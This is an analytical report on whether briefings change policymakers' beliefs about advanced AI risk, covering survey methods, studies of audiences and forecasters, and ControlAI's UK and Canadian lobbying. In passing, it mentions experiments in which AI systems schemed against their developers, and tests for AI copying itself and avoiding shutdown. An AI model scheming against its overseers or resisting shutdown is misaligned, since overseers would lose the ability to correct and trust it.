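# Do Briefings and Workshops Durably Change Policymakers' Beliefs about Advanced AI Risk?

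## What would count as a lasting change of belief

Briefings on AI risk are short meetings or documents that explain to policymakers how AI could cause serious harm. Campaign groups, researchers and AI companies all give them. Policymakers are people who shape public decisions, meaning elected legislators, ministers, civil servants and senior staff. Some organisations also run workshops, which last from half a day to several days and allow time for teaching, discussion or exercises. The most serious risk covered is advanced AI risk, the possibility that highly capable AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

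Briefings for policymakers are usually very short. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Senator Sanders scheduled a bipartisan session for 16 September 2026 at which the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two other speakers would address senators for one hour. ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefs UK lawmakers for 45 minutes.

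Suppose a legislator hears for the first time, in a 30-minute meeting, that AI might cause human extinction. She asks several questions, says she had no idea, and wants to keep the handout. Her visitors leave convinced that they have changed her mind, and they may be right. It is harder to know whether she will still hold that view in six months, when a bill comes up, and whether she will act on it.

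### What the meeting might change

At least five things could change in her case. She may gain knowledge, for example that in 2023 Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. Her beliefs may change, meaning what she holds to be true or likely, such as the probability she would put on an AI catastrophe. The issue may gain salience, meaning that it ranks higher among her concerns, whatever she believes about it. She may take a public position by signing a statement, cosponsoring a bill or voting. Finally, there may be policy action by the state, such as passing a law or giving a regulator a budget.

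Briefings fairly often inform policymakers without changing their beliefs. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's account of her work for ControlAI, describes parliamentarians who look at the 2023 statement and reply that chief executives are hyping AI to attract investment. They now know who signed it, but they draw a different conclusion from the signatures than the briefers do.

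AI can also be highly salient to a legislator who doesn't believe it poses a catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a US congressional roundtable at which each member raised anxieties about AI. One worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about fake pornography, and a third feared that a model's moral conclusions might block lethal military action. A legislator could leave a briefing much more worried about any of these problems without changing her view of extinction risk. The reverse can also happen: she might come to accept a one in twenty chance of catastrophe and still spend the next day on constituency casework.

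Her signature is also imperfect evidence of what she thinks. She might sign because she already agreed before the meeting, or because a friend in her party asked. She might also believe every word and refuse to sign because her party leadership objects.

A prime minister can voice worry about AI without having adopted a particular policy to address it, as a British example shows. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported in September that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. On 30 November, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, the prime minister told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction.

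### How to measure persistence

To test whether a briefing changes legislators' beliefs, researchers would recruit legislators who have all agreed to a briefing and ask them the same questions beforehand (the baseline survey). They would then randomly assign half to get the briefing now and the other half, the control group, to get it after the study ends. Both groups would answer the questions again right after the first half's briefing, and once more weeks or months later (the follow-up wave).

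The lottery makes the two groups alike except for the briefing and chance. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can then read differences between the groups as effects of the treatment, plus some random noise. The baseline shows who started out sceptical and makes the estimates more precise.

The control group matters because legislators keep hearing about AI after a briefing. Lawmakers in Washington pushed for stricter reporting rules after an autonomous hack that involved OpenAI models, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. In September 2026, the Otago Daily Times' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of human extinction* reported another push after the researchers' warning. Events like these reach lawmakers whether or not anyone has briefed them. If researchers surveyed only briefed legislators,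 they would attribute the effects of these events to the briefing.

Even when the control group gets no information, a difference in answers between the groups may not reflect a change in belief. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024) point out in *Information Experiments* that information redirects attention as well as shifting beliefs, so a legislator may give a more worried answer simply because the subject is on her mind. They suggest follow-up surveys as one remedy. Another is an "active" control group, which receives different information, in this case perhaps a 30-minute meeting on pandemic preparedness.

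Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at the follow-up wave. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, defines it as the effect at the later time divided by the effect at the earlier time, with both effects measured against the control group. Write $B$ for the briefed group and $C$ for the control group, with subscripts 0, 1 and 2 for baseline, immediately after and follow-up. Then

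$$\text{persistence} = \frac{(B_2 - B_0) - (C_2 - C_0)}{(B_1 - B_0) - (C_1 - C_0)}$$

In an example with invented numbers, two groups of legislators say whether they agree that advanced AI poses a real risk of human extinction.

| Share who support the statement (invented) | Baseline | Right after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed group | 30% | 48% | 38% |
| Control group | 30% | 32% | 34% |

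In the first row, support rises by 18 points, of which 8 remain at follow-up. Support in the control group, which had no briefing, was 2 points above its starting level at the first measurement and 4 points above it at follow-up. Subtracting these changes leaves an immediate effect of 16 points and a remaining effect of 4, so persistence is 4/16, or 25 per cent. Using only the first row would give 8/18, or 44 per cent, but 4 of those 8 points would have occurred without the briefing.

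The ratio can be low even if support in the briefed group never falls, though. If the briefed group had stayed at 48 per cent while the control group climbed to 44, persistence would again be 4/16, but the briefing would only have brought forward a change that was coming to everyone. All six numbers are therefore worth checking along with the ratio.

Sample size is another problem. With 100 legislators in each group, the standard error on the 4-point gap at follow-up is about 7 points, so researchers could not tell the gap from zero. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take roughly 1,150 people per group, and the House of Commons has only 650 members. Using baseline answers reduces the number needed, though probably not by enough. Coppock also notes that when the immediate effect is close to zero, the ratio can swing from large positive to large negative values.

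Coppock gathered 18 experiments in which members of the public answered questions after seeing some material and again about ten days later. On average, 44 per cent of the initial effect remained. Treatments he expected to last, because they gave people new information, kept 58 per cent of their effect, while those he expected to fade, mostly because they only brought an existing thought to mind, kept 18 per cent. In one of the experiments, on newspaper opinion pieces, he measured the effect a third time and found that 52 per cent remained after ten days but still 50 per cent after thirty. This evidence suggests that a meeting that tells a legislator something new ought to have a comparatively lasting effect.

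Less of the effect remains after longer gaps. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with a chatbot remained after one month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured effects over a longer period in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed UK policy issues by text with an AI system or a human persuader, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and many took part in several sessions. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. When 2,782 of the participants rated their views again five to ten months later, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the AI systems' effect from 12.9 to 1.9. So Coppock's plateau may not last for most of a year, although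 the studies differ in too many ways to combine their figures into one curve.

Legislatures take months to act, so a follow-up after ten days gives little evidence of what legislators will believe when they vote. A reasonable standard for a lasting change is a difference from a control group that remains after several months. The invented briefing, with 25 per cent of its effect left after six months, did fairly well by that standard.

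### Why apparent effects run high

A demand effect is a change in answers caused by guessing what the organisers want to hear. It seems to be a small problem in online surveys. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) reports five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, in which telling some participants what the researchers hoped to find did not, on average, alter the results. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) used deliberate hints of this kind in 11 standard tasks, and its bounds on the distortion averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), also concludes that the likely impact is limited.

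These findings apply poorly to a legislator's office. Mummolo and Peterson themselves note that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues given by researchers who deal with participants face to face. Briefings are full of such cues, and the people giving them have come to ask for something. Parliamentarians are also polite. García Martínez writes that they will not tell a visitor the meeting wasted their time, so she prefers to judge by what they do.

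Demand effects can make a briefing's immediate effect look larger, and its persistence lower, than they really were. If 6 of the 16 points in the invented example were courtesy that had worn off by the follow-up, the real immediate effect was 10 points and persistence was 4/10, or 40 per cent, rather than 4/16, or 25 per cent. If the briefers run the follow-up survey themselves, courtesy can inflate both the immediate and the follow-up effects. Haaland and colleagues describe a remedy called an "obfuscated" follow-up, in which researchers survey the same people again but present it as an independent study, with a different consent form and layout.

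Attrition, the loss of participants between survey waves, distorts results most when the people who leave differ from those who stay. With briefings they probably would, since a legislator who found the meeting silly has little reason to answer the organiser's email six months later. Suppose 38 of 100 briefed legislators still support the statement at follow-up. If all 38 reply but only half of the other 62 do, the survey will show 55 per cent support (38 of 69) rather than 38 per cent.

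*A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) distinguishes dropout before the treatment, which mostly limits how far a result generalises, from dropout after it, which can bias the comparison between groups. It also found that 60 per cent of 131 articles in a leading journal of political experiments never mentioned attrition. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) is an example of good practice. Researchers gave 1,104 Democrats a five-minute chat with a bot, and 924 came back a week later. Most of the effect had faded by then, and because the treatment and control groups returned at similar rates, uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the fading.

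Legislators who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more curious or more worried than those who ignore the invitation, so comparing the two groups would make the briefing look effective even if it had no effect. Randomly choosing whom to brief among those who accept removes this self-selection bias, but the result then applies only to the kind of person who accepts. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own study, whose participants had chosen to take part.

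### Why a belief might fade or last

The simplest reason a change of belief fades is that people forget the argument. García Martínez warns that a dense technical pitch can be "persuasive in the moment but quickly forgotten", and that a parliamentarian who cannot repeat an argument will be reluctant to speak on it. Coppock instead treats an attitude as a weighted average of considerations. A new consideration has an artificially high weight at first, which then falls even though the person still remembers it. On this view, the legislator would still remember the extinction argument in six months but give it less weight relative to everything else.

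She also goes back to her usual circle of colleagues, party officials and constituents, few of whom will have raised the subject. Other visitors will argue the opposite. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts at least 530 AI-related meetings with UK ministers between late 2024 and late 2025, mostly from official disclosures. At the department that leads on AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. lgonza, who wrote it, discloses belonging to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ministers' meetings are only a rough guide to what a backbencher hears. An AI accident would revive her worry, while a quiet year or a recession might push it out of mind.

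Several things could make the legislator's belief last. She might read further and come to hold the view for reasons of her own. She might sign a statement that journalists and voters then expect her to defend, which would make dropping the view embarrassing. Or she might find colleagues who agree, so that the subject keeps coming up without the visitors' help. These mechanisms are plausible, but they still need to be measured. Public commitment in particular could lead her to keep defending the position after she has stopped believing it.

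Findings about the public may not apply to policymakers. Policymakers may know a field well, in which case one meeting should move them less. On AI, however, García Martínez judged that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with the technology. In principle, policymakers have staff to check claims, but an MP typically has three to five, many of whom handle constituency work, and some peers have none. Policymakers also have many demands on their limited time, and party discipline can make legislators vote differently from what they think. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested opinion pieces on both elite and ordinary readers and found shifts of about half a point on a seven-point scale that lasted at least a month. Elite readers are not legislators, but the result is evidence against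 the idea that well-informed people can't be persuaded.

Several kinds of evidence each cover part of her case. Before-and-after surveys and structured debates on AI risk address the right subject and can show whether answers change, but without a control group they cannot show why. Campaign records show which lawmakers took a position after a meeting. Survey experiments study the right kind of person, and by showing officials new evidence they can isolate an immediate change of belief. Field experiments with legislators can measure effects on what they actually do. Training courses for officials and judges test whether more teaching achieves what an hour cannot. Deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue, show the effect of balanced material and time to talk. Technology assessments, which inform parliaments about a technology's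 consequences, provide evidence on slower institutional influence, and simulation exercises show what people decide under pressure. Much of the stronger evidence is about subjects other than AI, so we can only infer how it applies to the legislator and her 30 minutes.

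## Before-and-after surveys and structured debates on AI risk

The study that comes closest to measuring a briefing on advanced AI risk took place at a public lecture. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand and asked, for example, whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may interpret human goals better.

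Audience members could scan a code and fill in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question was what probability they put on AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Respondents picked one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, calculated averages from the midpoints of these ranges.

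About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people who had answered both. These respondents' mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70, but it moved by only one range, since the ranges in the middle are 20 points wide. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer twice, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Respondents also became somewhat more confident, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority was already 93 per cent and rose to 96, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85.

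How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the arguments.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

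None of the ten self-described experts moved up, but ten people are too few to conclude much from. If experts were as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that none of the ten would.

The study had no control group, but news events probably didn't change anyone's mind during the hour. Demand effects are the bigger worry, since participants had just spent that hour hearing why the risk is high and may have felt pressure to agree. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that anonymity reduces but doesn't remove it.

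They also didn't survey anyone again later, so the 6.4 points measure only the immediate effect. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the human persuaders' effect was about as large at first but had almost vanished months later.

The audience was unusual too. People who had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title started at 50 per cent, and few legislators would start that high. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, AI researchers answering a similar question gave a mean of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. Soares was also the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the paper, and Kestin moderated the event that he was studying. My main concern is that a single event can't separate the strength of an argument from the skill of one practised speaker. Biased reporting concerns me less, because they published the result about experts, which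 doesn't flatter the talk.

Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only in the second survey. Someone the talk had just impressed might well decide she had known only "a little" before it. That alone would put some of the people whose views shifted in the newcomer group and make the pattern in the table look steeper than it was.

### Articles, videos and interviews

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, tested news items in much the same way. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Each read or watched one of seven pieces, with 50 people per piece, and estimated the chance of human extinction from AI before and after. The average estimate rose after every piece, by about 4 to 11 points, with the largest rise after a *Time* article in which Yudkowsky called for shutting AI development down.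 In an earlier round with 500 American and Dutch participants, the average estimate similarly rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Neither round had a control group or a follow-up wave, so they don't show how long the increases lasted.

The Observatory also asked participants to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Depending on the piece, about 30 to 52 per cent ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. This mostly measures salience, since people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will have AI on their minds.

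The same question is more useful when people answer it without first seeing an article or video. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7 per cent of Americans surveyed this way named AI in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026. The last two figures show a 10-point rise in less than a year without any briefing, though the Observatory calls its method rough and each survey had only about 300 respondents.

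Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' opinions, and found that it hardly did. To check that one reading session could shift opinions at all, they also gave some participants excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. The 97 of these participants who passed a reading test came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, perhaps partly because the researchers used different questions on that topic before and after, which adds noise.

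Experts' views seem harder to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. One respondent complained that the text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

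Only 87 of the 111 got past the reading, which leaves about 22 people per text. An experiment that small could detect only a large effect, so it can't show that experts can't be persuaded. Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety worried least, and he suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. That may be right, but worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety, and some of the respondents who knew most worked on it. The experiment is also a weak test of his idea because the reading took under five minutes.

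Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers were much more like a briefing. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting arguments for advanced AI risk and discussing them. Gates emailed 86 of them five to six months later, and 82 replied, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Of those who answered, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

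The 95 per cent reply rate makes attrition a minor problem, and half reporting a lasting effect is a high share for one conversation. But Gates asked only whether the interview had had a lasting effect, yes or no, so a researcher who had come away thinking the arguments were poor could truthfully say yes. There was no baseline estimate or control group, and the person asking had spent an hour talking to them. Researchers who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). That could mean that real changes last, or that the same people gave polite answers both times.

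### Debates and long exposure

An audience can move the other way when opponents share the stage. In Toronto on 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* puts the vote beforehand at 67 per cent for the motion and 33 against. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reported that the side against had gained 4 per cent of the vote by the end and won. The shift is small, and partisans had a reason to vote tactically at the start because the side that gains votes wins. But the Toronto audience heard two prominent researchers on each side, whereas the Harvard audience heard one advocate and a moderator. Legislators who hear from both camps may end up with views close to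 those they started with.

An hour may be too short to change informed people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer exercise, a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The median expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives these figures and reports minimal convergence despite the structured debate.

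The Institute then tried again with people it chose because they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. Eleven "concerned" participants, all domain experts, worked with eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

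| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

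Nearly all the change in estimates came from the concerned group, and little of it seems to have been caused by the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. Of the questions they found, the one expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer in 2030 would, on average, narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5. As the table shows, the groups agreed that very capable AI was coming and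 nearly agreed about the next thousand years. They disagreed about how fast such AI would take over from humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that endanger people, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

This reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for many large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly traces the split over existential risk to different causal premises.

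This was a hard test of persuasion, because everyone had firm views before it began. The result wasn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift and 41 per cent called it complicated. The failure to agree on a number may matter less for policy than it seems. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

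The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. Language models went on to score much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated progress the most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI developments that then happened, against 24.6 per cent from the experts, Longterm Wiki reports. Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including some on subjects such as climate change and nuclear war, the two groups were about equally accurate.

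Sceptics who expected AI to take until 2450 to displace humans were relying partly on slow progress, so their mistaken benchmark forecasts ought to raise their estimates of extinction risk somewhat. Those mistakes don't show that they are wrong about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast they would come. In 2026 the panel answered a question from summer 2025 for the second time, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later wave, which covered the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The panel doesn't test any argument or briefing,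 but it can show how far beliefs drift while AI develops, a measurement that Kestin and Soares, the Observatory and Gates all lacked.

### Why newcomers might move more

Members of the public and newcomers at Harvard moved by several points after a short exposure, while forecasters who argued for weeks hardly moved. The forecasters need not have been stubborn. A simple explanation is that people who have already heard an argument have already adjusted their estimates for it, so hearing it again gives them no reason to change, while newcomers take in the whole argument at once.

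A less flattering explanation is that newcomers are more prone to demand effects. Someone with no settled view can easily give the answer that seems expected, while an expert has her own opinion to report. The Harvard data fit this explanation as well as they fit real persuasion. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, by 0.80 on the five-point scale. Kestin and Soares suggest that these people became more certain about a subject they had been unsure of, but the newcomers might equally have picked up the speaker's confidence.

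Some evidence suggests that demand effects don't fully explain the shifts in belief. Hou and colleagues' readers could easily have guessed what a packet of articles on AI catastrophe was meant to make them think. If they had only been trying to please the researchers, they should have changed their views on loss of control as well, and they didn't clearly do so. Demand effects also tend to be small in online surveys, which is somewhat reassuring about the Observatory's results but less so about results from a lecture hall.

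Gates's interviews don't fit either explanation well. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety were about as likely to say they had changed their minds as those who hadn't (correlation −0.06). Gates thought newcomers "maybe" tended to report more lasting effects but found it hard to tell. All the interviewees knew a great deal about AI, so the comparison is narrower than the one at Harvard. Even so, the link between familiarity and persuasion is less certain than the Harvard table suggests.

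One way to separate the two explanations is to vary what people know about the persuader's aim. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a set of experiments on conspiracy beliefs, researchers told some participants in advance that an AI would try to change their minds and presented the exchange to others as a debate. If newcomers at a talk on AI risk changed their views just as much after a similar warning, courtesy would be a less likely explanation. A follow-up survey alone wouldn't settle it, because the effects of courtesy fade, and so do real but shallow changes of belief.

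Judging by the parliamentarians García Martínez met, most legislators probably resemble the newcomers more than the experts, so a good briefing probably does shift many of their views on the day. It is less clear that the shift lasts, and the Harvard results give one reason for doubt. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well and people who didn't gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the newcomers gave higher estimates than the others. If newcomers who keep reading come to think like the people who already knew the arguments, some of that rise will disappear even if they remember the whole talk.

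## The record of campaigns that brief lawmakers on AI

Most of the public evidence on how real lawmakers respond to AI risk briefings comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence and employs García Martínez. ControlAI (2026) reports that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and the staff of more than 90 US congressional offices. It publishes its supporters' names, so anyone can check what those lawmakers did next. But it counts public positions rather than beliefs, and nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or people who work with it.

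### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI had no contacts in the UK Parliament when it started in late 2024. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others as well. She also kept writing to people who didn't reply, and some of them thanked her for it. She recommends reading a parliamentarian's past remarks in Hansard, the official record of debates, before meeting them.

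Two people from ControlAI usually attend the meeting. They show the parliamentarian the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories early on, because a lawmaker has little reason to believe a stranger who says AI could kill everyone. They explain that engineers train AI systems without fully understanding how the systems work, and describe experiments in which AI systems schemed against their developers. They point out that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft have to demonstrate safety first. They also bring opinion polls and newspaper articles to show that voters care. Then they ask the parliamentarian to support a short public statement, and ask whether a colleague might like a meeting too.

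ControlAI publishes its supporters' names on its website, then encourages them to speak publicly and advises them on debates, amendments and bills. lgonza and a co-author describe the process as a funnel from outreach to a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally action in parliament.

García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she personally gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met the parliamentarian in person or online in 126 of them and only staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent. According to lgonza and a co-author, ControlAI had 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses,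 and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time advisers had given the UK briefings.

García Martínez says growth was slow at first, then steady, and accelerated once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters. The published totals only partly fit this. In May 2025 she reported that a third of the 70 or so lawmakers she had met had signed, which suggests roughly 25 supporters. The campaign gained about 11 a month from then until it passed 100 in December 2025, and about five a month from December to early May. On 30 July 2026 the total was still "more than 125" (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The campaign may have run out of easily persuaded people, or its staff may have turned to a more ambitious request. Journalists may also have repeated an old figure.

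Some supporters have gone on to act in Parliament. The House of Lords debated AI risks on 8 January 2026. In a second debate on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked ministers about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He opened by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

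In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked on the amendment with Sobel. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza and a co-author wrote about it.

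On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict the technologies that lead to it and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and seldom have the government's support. The government refused to back this one, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security. Stan gave 13 November as the date of the bill's second reading, its first full debate. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that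 Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, would lead a separate debate.

ControlAI has used the same method in Canada. Samuel Buteau, who leads the campaign there, has met more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025 and given over 200 briefings in all. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) is his account of the campaign. More than 40 parliamentarians publicly support the Canadian statement, which calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. But the Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists the MP Martin Champoux as signing for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a Quebec nationalist party that won 22 seats in 2025. If the total includes them all, up to half of the supporters may have joined through a party decision rather than a personal one.

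In Canada, ControlAI has also testified before two Senate committees and two House of Commons committees, and it says its work led to a series of hearings. At one of them, Connor Leahy, its US director, urged MPs to prevent the development of superintelligence on Canadian soil, and Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of ControlAI, spoke next, according to the House of Commons transcript. At a Senate hearing, Leahy shared the panel with a professor of cybersecurity law who had concerns of her own, according to the Senate transcript. These hearings put the subject on the agenda, but testimony alone doesn't show that committee members agreed with the witnesses.

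Other groups publish much less. Kyriacos, an AI safety advocate, says that one email to Australia's Assistant Minister for Defence led to a meeting and a promise from the minister to write to a colleague in support of an AI safety institute. Kyriacos also quotes another advocate, Akash, who had 50 to 70 meetings with US congressional staff in May and June 2023. A promise and a count of meetings are weaker evidence than a list of signatures. For the United States, ControlAI also reports only meetings, with 18 members of Congress in about nine months.

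### What a signature shows

Because signing can be politically risky, a signature is a stronger signal than telling a visitor that the meeting was interesting. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staff and MPs, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than a hundred people then signed it.

Still, the statement commits its signatories to less than the campaign's purpose suggests. They first note only that the 2023 statement on extinction risk was made, which is a matter of record. They then praise specialised AI and say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Finally, they ask the UK to deliver on its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. A Labour MP who thinks extinction far-fetched could sign to hold the government to that promise. García Martínez fairly interprets a signature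 as acknowledging the concern that AI could cause extinction, but an MP can acknowledge that concern and still think extinction very unlikely.

García Martínez writes that early supporters saw more risk in signing, and that later ones found it easier because trusted colleagues had already signed. Later signatures are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than early ones.

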